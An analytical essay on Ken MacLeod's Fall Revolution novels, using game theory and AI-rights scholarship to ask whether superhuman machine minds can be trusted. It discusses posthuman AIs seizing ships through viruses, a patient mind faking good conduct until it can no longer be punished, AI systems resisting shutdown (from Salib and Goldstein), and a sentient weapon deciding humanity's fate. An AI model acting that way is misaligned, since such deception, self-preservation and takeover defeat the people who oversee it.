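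MacLeod's own test, whether a being shares human emotional capacities, divides the machines differently. Dee has a human body and apparently human wants, so she would probably pass, while the Jovians would probably fail even if they are conscious. The test explains why a reader can cheer for Dee and still side with Ellen May. It also makes a mind's rights depend on how easily humans can imagine being that mind, which disadvantages minds very unlike ours.

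The colonists mistrust artificial intelligences because of what happened at Jupiter, and they treat that danger as grounds for owning even machines that had nothing to do with it. The abolitionists could make the opposite mistake and conclude that, because nobody may own a conscious machine, the fast folk stored on New Mars should be woken. The principle does cover the fast folk, and the colonists can hardly dismiss stored minds when they store their own dead the same way and hope to revive them. But waking the fast folk might destroy the colony. An abolitionist can consistently hold that they have as good a claim to freedom as Dee and still leave them switched off, though if they are ever woken, they may ask why her freedom was more urgent than theirs.

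## Whether a stronger mind can be trusted to keep its word

After Ellen May loses the debate, the Solar Union tries Mary-Lou Smith's policy of talking to the Jovians. They stop the viruses and explain the wormhole, but the peace breaks down when they get hold of some ships.

### How the standoff ends

The ships come from New Mars. When Ellen May arrives there through the wormhole, the colonists learn that the Jovians are awake and willing to deal. Hanson says many groups in the colony decide to trade with Jupiter and send ships back through the Malley Mile, ignoring the Solar Union's warnings about viruses. Something from Jupiter then takes over the ships.

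Readers remember the takeover differently. Hanson attributes it to viruses "from somewhere on Jupiter". Sullivan thought an actual Jovian had seized the ship, and compared the Jovian to one of the godlike Powers in Vernor Vinge's fiction. Farrell writes that the fast folk cheat at the first opportunity and "try to borg everyone they can reach", after the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb other peoples into a collective mind. If Sullivan is right, a Jovian chose to break the peace. If a virus was responsible, it might have been left over from their ancestors' two centuries of broadcasts, and the Jovians may only have failed to remove it.

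Humans respond by killing every mind in Jupiter. Fantasy Literature's review *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* says that Ellen May decides to attack. The weapon is almost certainly the comets that Publishers Weekly mentions in the battle near the end. Comets would also fit the account in SF Reviews' page *The Cassini Division*, where she plans to destroy Jupiter secretly and quickly, before the rest of civilisation can raise moral objections. The Division was therefore preparing the means to kill the Jovians well before they gave it a reason to do so.

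Hanson reports that after the victory Ellen May eventually spends some time as an upload and realises that she was wrong to think such minds have no inner life. So on her own evidence, the beings in Jupiter were probably conscious. She never gets home. A Goodreads reader named Josh describes her at the end as separated from the Solar Union by thousands of light years and thousands of years, watching capitalists on a talk show and promising herself that socialism's day will come again.

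In a comment on MacLeod's reply to his critics, weareastrangemonkey recalls David Reid pointing out that the Solar Union would have done better for itself by letting the Jovians run up the wormhole to New Mars. Reid explains why it didn't by asking "what are socialists for?", a surprising compliment from him. Another commenter, SimonH, is less charitable to the colonists, who he says nearly got everyone enslaved.

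### Punishing minds that don't last

Farrell gives two reasons why nobody could have relied on the Jovians' word. The first is that they die or turn into new beings so fast that future retaliation means little to them. Game theorists call the weight of later rewards and punishments the "shadow of the future", and Farrell thinks this shadow is very short for the Jovians.

An example with figures invented for this report shows how short it could be. Suppose a Jovian thinks 1,000 times faster than a human and has a discount factor of 0.95 for each year it experiences, perhaps because it has a one-in-twenty chance every year of dying or becoming somebody else. After about 13.5 of these years, or five days by a human clock, the factor has shrunk to 0.5, below which Shalizi's bandits should cheat.

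| Delay before humans can punish | Delay as the Jovian experiences it | Weight the Jovian gives the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 99% |
| 1 day | nearly 3 years | 87% |
| 5 days | nearly 14 years | just under 50% |
| 30 days | 82 years | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | practically nothing |

On these figures, a Jovian would fear the forts in orbit but not the Solar Council. The forts' shots land within the hour, soon enough to hit the culprit. The Council's comets take a year to arrive, and by then they would hit Jovians who are strangers to the culprit, so no Jovian would change its behaviour today to avoid them.

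The problem is partly that humans are slow. They could make a treaty with such minds if every exchange finished within a day or so and cheating were punished at once. To act that quickly, the Union would probably have to let machines decide when to fire, and it doesn't trust machines with decisions. It would also have to accept that a mistake could start a war before any human knew about it.

A patient and stable mind would not have this weakness. If the discount factor were 0.9999 for each subjective year, the Jovian would take almost seven years of human time to reach the threshold, long enough for the threat of a comet to affect its decision. Speed does not rule out such patience, and a fast mind that expected to remain itself for a million years might plan further ahead than any human.

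Short-lived beings can also keep long promises if they have institutions that outlast them. In 2015 the British Treasury finished repaying money that the government had borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners, more than a century after everyone who signed for the loan had died. But for a Jovian treasury running a thousand times faster, the same record would cover only 66 days of human time.

Even endless patience might not be enough. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon, whose work Farrell uses for his other argument, describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff they may not be able to keep the peace, however long they expect to live in the same town. Tit-for-tat works for bandits because a cheated bandit can retaliate next time, but a gunslinger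 who has been shot dead can't. If one successful betrayal by either side would wipe out the other, humans and Jovians are in the same position as the gunslingers, and the calculations about patience no longer help them.

### Promises from a rival who is growing stronger

Farrell's other reason is that enormously strong parties can't be relied on to consider the interests of the weak. A party that is about to become strong can't make a believable promise to behave well later, because by then nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. This is a commitment problem, and Farrell says that MacLeod's reasoning is remarkably close to one of the explanations for war in Fearon's paper.

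Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes go to war. War destroys things both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If one side would win 70 per cent of the time, the two could divide what is in dispute in roughly that proportion and avoid the deaths. Fearon finds two main reasons why they sometimes don't. They may have secrets about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about them, or they may know of a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

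A shift in power can produce the second kind of failure. In Fearon's model, a rising side makes a demand in every round, and a declining side either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war gets everything from then on. Call the total stake 1 per round, the discount factor δ, and the declining side's cost of fighting *c*. Its chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next round onwards. Fearon writes the model in terms of the rising side's chances, but in the declining side's terms, it should attack now if

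*p*₁/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[*p*₂/(1 − δ) − *c*]

The left-hand side is what the declining side can expect from war, which is the value of holding the whole prize forever, multiplied by its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting. The right-hand side is the most it can get from peace. Even if the rival hands over the whole prize this round, in later rounds it will concede only as much as the declining side could win by fighting then.

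Suppose humans are the declining side, with δ = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance of winning today. Their choice depends on how that chance changes over time.

| Humans' chance of winning later | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no decline) | 8.5 | 8.65 |
| 88% | 8.5 | 8.47 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.45 |

If the humans' chance of winning stays the same, they should keep the peace. If the Jovians are about to become nearly unbeatable, war is worth almost six times as much as peace. Even a drop of two percentage points in the humans' chance of winning makes war the better choice, because the example sets the losses from fighting at only half the value of a single round. If their chance will fall to 10 per cent, humans should keep the peace only if their losses from fighting would equal at least eight rounds of everything in dispute.

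The size of *c* therefore matters a great deal, and *c* can include more than human losses. Anyone who thinks that killing conscious Jovians is terrible in itself has to count their deaths too, and might easily arrive at a value above eight. Ellen May gives their deaths no weight, so her *c* is small, and under the model she should attack.

Patience makes the humans more likely to attack, which is the opposite of its effect on the bandits. If humans cared so little about the future that δ was 0.2, attacking would be worth only 0.625 to them, while accepting a generous offer would be worth at least 1. They would take the Jovians' gifts and leave the consequences to their descendants. Ellen May expects to live for centuries more, so she has strong reason to consider those consequences now.

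Fearon's argument repairs some weak points in her case, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the Jovians want. In the model, the trouble comes from the situation, since each side knows the other's aims perfectly and neither is especially greedy. A Jovian could sincerely promise to respect human interests and later have no reason to keep the promise, and a perfect lie detector would not reveal this in advance.

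She also doesn't have to show that the Jovians would ever attack. Fearon says the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In the novel, a posthuman voice offers humans wildlife reserves, which would be a peace of this kind. Nobody would be killed, but humans would have no say in how large the reserves were.

Giving the Jovians what they ask for may also make them stronger. Fearon's example is the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use his improved position to demand more. A ship from New Mars is a more dangerous concession than an island. Fearon notes that two sides can avoid this problem if they can make concessions small enough that no single one changes the balance of power much.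 But an uploaded mind can copy itself, so a single ship might be all the Jovians need to get out of the Division's reach for good.

Powell (2006) argues that the three kinds of commitment problem in Fearon's paper, including the gunslingers' and the Finns', all depend on a large, rapid shift in power. Fast minds are likely to produce such shifts. A change that took a human empire a century could happen in Jupiter in five weeks, leaving the Solar Council little time to adjust the terms.

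The rising power could also be a human society. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states and predicts a significant risk of war when one of them is close to building a superintelligence. The Solar Union has a similar reason to fear New Mars. With Jovian partners, or with the fast folk it keeps in storage, the colony could become stronger than the Union without wishing it any harm.

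Fearon also says that a rising state can avoid being attacked by giving up or sharing some of its new strength. European governments used to do this through what they called compensation, in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains too. The Jovians did something similar when they explained the wormhole. The explanation gave humans a power they had lacked, but it also brought the ships.

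The humans, as the declining side, could try to make their threat permanent. If they could bind themselves to fight later, however bad the odds, the Jovians would gain less from growing. The Division might, for example, set comets on a course for Jupiter and promise to turn them aside each year that the peace held. It would have to keep doing this for ever, and the threat would work only while the Jovians had nowhere else to live.

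### What the ending can prove

The novel's ending fits Farrell's analysis well, but MacLeod could have written a different one. John Grigg (2000), in *Re: The Cassini Division*, had hoped the posthumans would be noble but misunderstood. In his version, humans launch an attack that ends in disaster for them, the two sides reach some sort of reconciliation, and the posthumans explain why they sent the viruses. Nearly everything before the climax would suit Grigg's ending as well as MacLeod's, and Smith would then be the one proved right.

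Several readers thought MacLeod made things too easy for Ellen May. Kara.Reviews complains of a rushed resolution in which she turns out to be right about everything and conveniently fixes it, "maybe". On Goodreads, Peter Tillman calls the ending weak and pat, but Grady finds it shadowed and morally inconclusive. Grady has a point. Ellen May was right that the Jovians would turn on humans, but that makes her other mistake worse, because she told everyone they had no minds and then killed a whole population of conscious beings.

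It isn't clear how many of the Jovians were guilty. Viruses from Jupiter, or a single Jovian aboard a ship, would show that at least one of them broke the peace. If the Jovians did not all want the same thing, the ones who talked to the Solar Union may have been sincere but unable to control the one that took the ships. This would still be a serious problem for anyone making a treaty, since a government that can't restrain its members can't deliver what it promises. It would also mean that the comets killed sincere negotiators as well as the Jovian that took the ships.

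The experiment was also a poor test of how the Jovians would behave towards neighbours who were not threatening to kill them. After two centuries under fire, they may have guessed that the Division was preparing to attack without warning, which would have given them Ellen May's own reason to strike first. They might have seized the ships because they were predators, or because the ships were their only way to escape the guns, and the takeover would have looked the same in either case.

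Fearon's theory makes the betrayal look rather stupid, because a rising power gains by waiting and the Jovians moved while humans could still destroy them. Andrew Lias (2000), in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, reports that MacLeod had publicly named only one intentional moral, that posthumans should finish upgrading themselves before acting aggressively. The moral is a joke, but it is good strategic advice. The Jovians may have ignored it because they were too short-lived to wait, as Farrell's argument about retaliation suggests, or because they were frightened.

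The joke also makes the patient Jovian less reassuring. Patience keeps a mind honest as long as others can punish it, but it also lets a dishonest mind behave perfectly until they no longer can. If the Jovians had been steadier, the Solar Union might have had decades of excellent relations with them, which from outside would have looked the same as the start of a real peace, and then lost everything.

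Strong parties sometimes keep faith with weak ones, as the Division does in the novel. It could take over the Solar Union whenever it liked. Farrell says the relationship works only because the Division's members refrain from using their strength against their own people, and that there would be trouble if they were as self-interested as many politicians. He thinks the Division is closer to the fast folk than it realises. The Union's defence of New Mars, which so amused Reid, is a second example. In both cases the stronger side cared what happened to the weaker one.

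Families work in the same way. Broderick points out that people usually welcome their children as successors, and may even be programmed to do so. Parents raise children who will one day be stronger than they are and can't bind them to an enforceable promise, but most parents don't think this justifies attacking them first. The difficulty, as Broderick says, is deciding whether "mind children" count as children, and humans had no part in bringing up the Jovians.

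The historical evidence for Fearon's argument is also mixed. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth only made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, and was not enough by itself to make it fight. Other shifts in power have been peaceful, such as when the United States overtook Britain in the decades around 1900.

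### Whether trade could have kept the peace

The colonists on New Mars thought they could do business with the posthumans on Jupiter. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a serious argument for trying something similar with real machines. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can outperform humans at most valuable work and pursue long plans of their own. They assume that some of these systems will have goals that conflict with people's.

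Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to switch the system off or reprogram it if its goals are wrong, since a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A system that can plan will resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it has been shut down. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which betrayal means disabling the other side for good.

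Threatening the system with punishment adds little, since it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting it as the machines become more capable, and because the right helps one side only at the other's expense. A contract in which both sides agree not to destroy each other would be useless, because the destroyed side could not sue.

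Salib and Goldstein propose giving machines the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, without anyone having to settle whether they are conscious. Humans might give a machine computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and billions of them would be worth far more than anything either side could win in a war. A machine that owns property also has something to lose, so courts can fine it.

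MacLeod has a comic version of the same idea in *The Stone Canal*. As Farrell recounts, a small Kazakh workers' republic that is short of money sells nuclear deterrence by contract. A client that suffers a nuclear attack and gets no compensation can call for a strike on the attacker. Anyone bribing the republic to use its bombs for aggression would have to offer more than all its clients were paying. Suppose a hundred clients each pay a million dollars a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, their business is worth a billion dollars to the republic, so it would lose by accepting a bribe of half that. Farrell calls the scheme "gloriously loopy" and notes that a reader who took it too seriously would start to wonder whether the republic could be trusted to deliver.

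For trade to bind the Jovians, they would have to want something that humans could supply. Salib and Goldstein use the economic theory of comparative advantage to answer the worry that machines will outdo people at everything. Suppose that in an hour a Jovian can design 1,000 engines or mine 100 tonnes of metal, while a human can design one engine or mine ten tonnes. The Jovian is better at both, but if the human mines ten tonnes and swaps them for ten designs, the human ends the hour with ten designs instead of one. The Jovian spends 36 seconds on those designs and gets metal that would have taken it six minutes to mine.

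This explains why the Jovians might hire humans, but not why they would let humans keep the mine. They could take the metal and use the miners' bodies as raw material too. Trade is better for them only if seizing things is difficult, which again requires humans to have some power to resist. Humans' slowness also makes them less attractive as trading partners. A Jovian who ordered ten tonnes of metal would experience an hour of human work as a six-week wait.

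The Jovians' possible gain from cheating on any one bargain would also have to be small compared with what they would lose. The New Mars traders sent ships whose computers a virus could infect, which gave the Jovians a chance to leave Jupiter and lose only one set of customers. Future trade in metal was unlikely to be worth more to them than that. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on many modest transactions, so the loss of the ships is evidence more against careless trade than against their proposal.

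New Mars had no court with any power over Jupiter either. Its arbitration works between people who share neighbours, insurers and a reputation, and a Jovian had none of these, nor any property on New Mars that an arbitrator could seize. Under Salib and Goldstein's scheme, the Jovians would have built up property among humans first, and a company might have held it for them. A company can outlive its members, so successive short-lived Jovians could have shared an interest in keeping its assets. That would make short-lived minds easier to punish, provided each generation cared what it handed on.

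Trade doesn't always prevent war, even between parties that have courts and property. Salib and Goldstein suggest that economic ties may explain why trading nations fight less than isolated ones. But Germany was Russia's largest trading partner in 1913, and the two were at war a year later. A government that expects its rival to become dangerously strong may give up a lot of trade to prevent that.

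The best time to start trading with the Jovians would have been during the quarantine, when they couldn't leave and the Division could still enforce a bargain. Instead, the Division shot at everything that rose from the planet, which left the Jovians with nothing to lose. The two sides could have begun by trading information, which needs no ships. A human clerk could have written down a Jovian answer to a physics question on paper and kept it away from every computer. The clerk would have run some risk if signals from Jupiter could damage minds as well as machines, but losing a clerk would not have threatened the Solar Union's survival.

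## What each society does about superhuman machines, and what it costs

The Solar Union already runs a civilisation of 30 billion people without electronics, so copying answers from Jupiter onto paper would have suited it. Three other societies in the series face superhuman machines, or the prospect of them, under different rules.

| Society | Rule | Who enforces it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
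| US/UN, in *The Star Fraction* | No research into artificial intelligence | Technology police and armed satellites | Scientists work in fear | A machine mind evolves without any researcher |
| Solar Union | No electronic computers, and nothing leaves Jupiter | The Cassini Division | Slow machines, and dependence on a military elite | Ships from New Mars give the Jovians a way out |
| New Mars | The fast folk stay in storage, and owners control other machines | Owners and arbitrators | Conscious machines live as property | A few traders take a risk on everyone's behalf |
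| Scotland, in *The Sky Road* | Almost nobody touches computers | Custom, and a closed guild of engineers | Centuries without spaceflight | People need the forbidden knowledge to return to space |

### Banning the research

The US/UN outlaws work on artificial intelligence and on raising human intelligence, but keeps the exact boundaries secret. This makes some sense, because ambitious people could use a published list of dangerous experiments as a guide. American law has similarly long treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But scientists who don't know the boundaries must either avoid whole fields or risk crossing them.

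Janis Taine, a biologist, works on memory drugs. According to the page *Ken MacLeod*, "men in black" from Stasis, the US/UN's technology police, order her to stop. She hires Moh Kohn to guard her while she escapes to Norlonto, an anarchist district in north London. According to the Kirkus notice of MacLeod's first novel, the US/UN executed Kohn's father, a programmer and revolutionary. Killing programmers is a risky way to control software because it makes enemies of the people best able to get round the controls.

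The police also have no creator to arrest and no laboratory to raid for the Watchmaker, the machine mind they fear most, because it became intelligent by evolving. Glenn describes it as financial software that seems to have started the revolution. Its name probably comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, which MacLeod says haunts the novel. Dawkins's book explains how natural selection produces complicated designs without a designer.

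If the police fail, the US/UN still has its satellite lasers. Orbit's page for the novel describes Space Defence lining them up for "the hour of the Watchmaker". The US/UN could panic and use them to destroy all the planet's technology, leaving the survivors in something like the Stone Age. Publishers Weekly calls the AI a potential doomsday machine, but the description fits the lasers at least as well. Wrecking civilisation to stop a machine mind would be justified only if the government were very sure that the mind would have done worse.

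According to TV Tropes' *Fall Revolution*, Kohn's sentient gun decides that everyone would be better off without the Watchmaker minds, and they are destroyed before people can learn whether they are benign. TV Tropes is a wiki that anyone can edit, but Sullivan, who thought these minds innocent, also says they were destroyed. The US/UN therefore gets the result it wanted because an intelligent machine decided the matter, which is the kind of thing its ban was supposed to prevent.

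The gun may also have outlived the ban. According to TV Tropes, the later books strongly imply that it became the basis of the General, the AI behind the Sheenisov, the army that spread the true knowledge. If so, the gun, which had decided on the Watchmaker's destruction, was the last intelligent machine left afterward and went on to conquer much of Asia.

### Giving up the computers

The Solar Union's mechanical computers go back to the Sheenisov army. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Sky Road*, mentions the Sheenisov's "weird, invulnerable Babbage computers", which they were using in the mid-21st century, before any virus came from Jupiter. Kirkus also says that the General was running the Sheenisov. If the General also ran them in the branch of history that leads to the Solar Union, an AI may have commanded the army that first relied on the machines humans later used to protect themselves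 from AI.

Besides losing speed, the Union has to put effort into precautions against dangers that may not exist. TV Tropes quotes a passage from *The Cassini Division* about the "Langford hack", named after the writer David Langford, whose stories feature images that harm anyone who looks at them. The narrator thinks the hack is only a rumour, "replicating down the centuries like an old joke", but people still guard against it. They can't safely stop, because nobody knows what minds far cleverer than theirs could invent. Each new fear therefore adds a precaution that no experiment can show to be unnecessary.

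The Union also disapproves of full-immersion virtual reality, which it regards as a step towards another Singularity. It uses armed satellites around Earth against outbreaks of self-copying machines. The US/UN had used similar satellites to keep the whole planet obedient, but according to TV Tropes, the Union does not use its satellites against people.

None of these precautions binds New Mars, whose colonists never agreed to the Union's rules. To keep their ships away from Jupiter, the Union would have had to close the wormhole or govern the colony at the other end, and Wilde already suspected that the Division wanted to govern it.

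### Who controls the Division

The Division answers to the Solar Union in principle. Ellen May sits on its Central Committee, as Danny Reviews notes. When the civilians on the Solar Council's side win the argument for talking to the Jovians, the talks go ahead. But the Division had planned to destroy Jupiter before the rest of the Union could object, and Ellen May, who lost the debate, eventually decides on the attack she had wanted.

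Real parliaments have often controlled armies through money. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament could refuse to pay for one. The Solar Union has no money to withhold. Its people could refuse to supply the Division, but that would disarm the force that protects them from a nearby enemy.

The officers also serve for centuries, so the Council can't wait for them to retire. They know much more about the Jovians than the delegates do, and they work at least 590 million kilometres from Earth, so a delegate who suspects them of exaggerating the danger has hardly anyone else to ask.

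Two American scholars recommended different ways to keep soldiers loyal. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that a government should let officers run military affairs as professionals, and that officers should stay out of politics in return. Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), thought it safer to keep soldiers close to civilian society and its values. Neither remedy fits the Division very well, because whether to exterminate the Jovians is a political question as well as a military one, and the Division is an elite that chooses its own members and lives near Jupiter, far from civilian life.

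Farrell nevertheless thinks that every utopia will have a force like this. He sees a permanent tension in MacLeod's work between "a fragile space of freedom" and the specialists in violence who say they are protecting it. He thinks MacLeod distrusts state violence but understands that it is sometimes necessary. In a comment on MacLeod's reply to his critics, a reader named Matt similarly says of social democracy that no political system can be excused "from the chore of its own continuation". A commenter on Farrell's essay, mds, finds the same arrangement in Iain M. Banks's Culture, where enormous firepower and a dirty-tricks branch protect people who live with very little coercion.

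The officers' part-time altruism, as Farrell calls it, explains why they don't rule the people they protect, but the Union can't control that altruism. If recruits began to believe the doctrine literally, or if the officers decided that the Council was endangering humanity, the Union would have no way to stop them. Their altruism could even make a coup more likely, because people who would die to protect a society may also be willing to overrule it for its own good.

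Farrell thinks such a force can produce worse than Ellen May. He finds its real dark side in two of MacLeod's later novels, *The Execution Channel* and *Intrusion*, where torture has become routine. Ellen May is a fanatic, but she at least argues her case to a delegate, which officials who hurt people as part of their daily work may never have to do.

### Leaving it to the owners

New Mars has no legislature to ban waking the fast folk, so it relies on habit, contracts and fear. According to TV Tropes, the colonists avoid electronics wired directly into the brain because a posthuman could use them to take over a person's body. They also disapprove of full-immersion virtual reality, as the Solar Union does. These taboos require little sacrifice and work as long as everyone shares them.

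The colony's machines suffer most. TV Tropes says that people in the series often regard artificial minds and uploads as "flatlines", convincing simulations without consciousness, and treat them as property. They regard the fast folk as horrifyingly dangerous but still people, in a sense. So in practice, people are more likely to regard a mind as a person if it is powerful enough to frighten them. This resembles the philosophy of Ellen May, who despises New Mars. Dee Model is an exception, since she wins her freedom and, according to TV Tropes, goes back to Reid as his partner.

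Owners have a reason to look after dangerous property if they will have to pay for the damage it does. A colonist whose robot wrecks a neighbour's house can compensate the neighbour, but nobody could pay for the destruction of the colony, and nobody would be left to compensate. Someone who wakes the fast folk to recover a dead wife gets the whole benefit if it works and bears only a small part of the risk.

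Robert Nozick, one of MacLeod's sources for New Mars, offered a possible remedy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people could forbid a very risky activity if they compensated those the ban disadvantaged. For example, if an epileptic is forbidden to drive, his neighbours might owe him the cost of taxis. The colonists could likewise pay the bereaved to leave the fast folk switched off. But everyone would have to respect the arrangement, and without a state, anyone who refused could look for a protection firm willing to take his side.

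The danger also grows with the number of groups that can make the decision. Suppose that 100 groups could each take some disastrous risk, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of deciding to take it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A colony made up almost entirely of cautious people could therefore still be unlikely to last two years.

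Many groups decided separately to trade with Jupiter, and the trade went wrong in much this way. SimonH, commenting on MacLeod's reply, recalled another reader calling it an honest mistake. It may have been, and honest mistakes are harder to prevent than crimes because the people making them don't hide or hesitate.

### Falling back to Earth

The people of *The Sky Road* escape the fast folk through a catastrophe. In the 2050s Myra Godwin's small republic owns nuclear weapons that, according to Publishers Weekly's *Sky Road* (2000), were planted in orbit decades earlier. They are her last means of resisting the Sheenisov. TV Tropes says a final nuclear war then destroys all electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and everything in orbit with a chain of collisions.

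Both effects are real, though the novel greatly exaggerates them. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a burst of radio energy that can overload circuits far away. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A wrecked satellite becomes a cloud of fragments that can wreck other satellites, a chain of collisions called Kessler syndrome after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. At 10 kilometres a second, a one-gram fragment carries as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour. Debris more than about 1,000 kilometres up can stay there for centuries.

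The war comes just in time to stop the project that leads to Jupiter. Markus (2010), in *Ken MacLeod The Sky Road*, explains that David Reid's space organisation, which consists mainly of bonded labour camps, is about to make its final push off the planet. In the other future, Reid's people get away and forced labourers build the wormhole, but in *The Sky Road* humanity is stuck on Earth for centuries. Since nobody can reach Jupiter to build the fast folk, they almost certainly never come into being there.

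The Sheenisov fail to take over the Earth. SimonH asked MacLeod how they could have lost to the Greens when they had better technology. MacLeod replied that they had not lost in combat. They needed to advance at just the right speed, but the West collapsed sooner than they expected because of Myra's migration, the fall of the Net and the loss of access to space. The Greens took the cities, and the Sheenisov advance "ran into the sand". MacLeod admitted that this was a bit of a handwave, but it does explain why this future has no Solar Union.

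Centuries later, the historian Clovis lives in what Publishers Weekly calls a "bucolic near-utopia" with almost no violence. People there have a superstitious dread of computers and electronics. They call any technology beyond the mechanical "black knowledge", according to Speculiction's *Review of The Sky Road by Ken Macleod* (2013). They leave such technology to the Tinkers, a clan of travelling engineers who build optical computers called seer-stones with nanotechnology they only partly understand. The Tinkers can keep the old machines going but can no longer invent new ones.

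The arrangement is much gentler than the US/UN's. Clovis loses his studentship and his job for helping his lover Merrial, a Tinker, steal Myra's files, whereas the US/UN executed Kohn's father. People also still benefit from the old civilisation's science. TV Tropes reports that genetic engineering has given them a lifespan of about 250 years, which they pass on to their children. But they fear that science, and might not be able to repair its results if those began to fail.

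Thinking machines still exist despite the dread. Kirkus says that Clovis and Merrial get into an ancient computer that still contains Parvus, Myra's artificial intelligence. The Tinkers need the files, which respectable people are afraid to open, because the new spaceship may be in danger, presumably from the wreckage Myra left in orbit. Speculiction compares the novel with Leigh Brackett's *The Long Tomorrow* (1955), in which Americans outlaw cities after a nuclear war and two boys go looking for the forbidden technology anyway.

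In her essay for Reactor, Walton says that the greens and barbarians have won and that "it doesn't seem like such a bad thing". She thinks she may like Clovis's world better than Ellen May's. She also reports that a character who has lived from Myra's time to Clovis's thinks people can now better withstand the temptations that once destroyed the world. But the later people have hardly been tempted yet, since most of them have no computer on which to copy a mind and their first spaceship is still under construction.

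Clovis's Scotland is an unusually pleasant example of the decline that MacLeod (2008), in *The Star Fraction — Introduction to the American Edition*, expects when a society loses its technology. That makes it easy to forget the people who lived through the fall. Kirkus credits Myra with averting global war and possible extinction, while TV Tropes says she ended civilisation, and both may be right. Clovis's contemporaries call Myra the Deliverer, but they are descended from people who survived the fall.

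### Whether people could live in these societies

Allbery finds the Solar Union and New Mars implausible because he thinks most people want government to provide predictable rules, so that they can make plans and stop thinking about politics. He calls constantly testing your power against other groups "a sport, not a governing philosophy". He compares the contest between the two societies to a promised clash of European monarchies that turns out to be a fight between Liberland and Sealand, two tiny self-declared states. He finds it especially hard to believe that people recovering from a worldwide collapse would throw away every institution that had once given them order.

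Allbery's objection is stronger against Ellen May's philosophy than against the life most of her fellow citizens seem to lead. In a passage he quotes, she boasts that the Union has replaced morality with convention and bravery with safety. Conventions are predictable rules, and people who are safe and well supplied can ignore politics. The page *Ken MacLeod* suggests that the Union's institutions work mainly because nearly everyone believes in their benefits. This still doesn't explain what happens when two groups of citizens want the same thing and neither will give way.

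New Mars does have rules, which people buy from protection firms and arbitrators. Allbery could reply that choosing your own law is tiring and most people would gladly let someone else do it. He could add that the colony is least predictable where the stakes are highest, because a contract between two colonists doesn't stop a third from waking the fast folk.

Readers who commented on MacLeod's reply disagreed about what New Mars was for. Bianca Steele had first taken it for a vicious satire of Texas, or something similar. Stevenjohnson called it a cool version of Galt's Gulch, the capitalists' hideaway in Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. SimonH thought the lack of a social safety net should have caused more trouble than it does. MacLeod answered that New Mars was neither a satire nor "an entirely serious attempt at a libertaria". He said he had not researched every institution or made it able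 to withstand objections, including his own, and had probably taken many features from libertarian pamphlets he came across, to add colour.

He therefore concedes much of Allbery's complaint about detail. Speculiction wanted a working anarchy like the one Ursula Le Guin built in *The Dispossessed*, and found the fuller background of *The Sky Road* only partly satisfying. But the way New Mars fails doesn't depend on those details. Any society in which many people can separately take a risk that falls on everyone will have the same problem, even with excellent courts.

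The Solar Union's record is easier to doubt, because its 30 billion people do without electronics for two centuries with hardly any state to compel them, and in most societies somebody would cheat. The viruses make this more believable, since they infect any receiver that is switched on. Without them, a voluntary ban on useful machines would probably last only until someone could profit from using one.

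### Comparing possible futures

In *Ken MacLeod's Permanent Revolution* (2009), the literary scholar Phillip Wegner gives a reason for the series not to settle on one of these societies, which he calls "Utopian Possible Worlds" in the subtitle. According to Michael Froggatt's review of the collection *Red Planets* for Strange Horizons, Wegner reads the novels in the context of the end of the Cold War and concentrates on small revolutionary groups facing political and moral dilemmas in a crisis. Wegner concludes that MacLeod offers no single utopia but "the future as permanent revolution", in which people again have the power and responsibility to act politically.

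Trotsky used "permanent revolution" for a revolution that could not safely stop halfway or within one country. Wegner uses the phrase more broadly, to mean that no political arrangement is ever final. His subtitle also includes *Augenblick*, German for "moment". He takes the term from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, who used it for the brief time in which a decisive act can change a situation. The two futures of the Fall Revolution illustrate this idea because they separate at one person's decision.

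The announcement of a talk by Wegner, Science Fiction Research Cluster's *Ken McLeod Roundtable Discussion!* (2005), names Francis Fukuyama as his main opponent. Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the last stage of political history. Wegner thought MacLeod's novels reopened that question and expressed the same energies as the protests against corporate globalisation around 2000. This reading is part of a wider theory in which, according to Rieder's *Utopia, SF, and the Ideology of Form* (2015), Wegner values science fiction for showing that people can change their historical circumstances.

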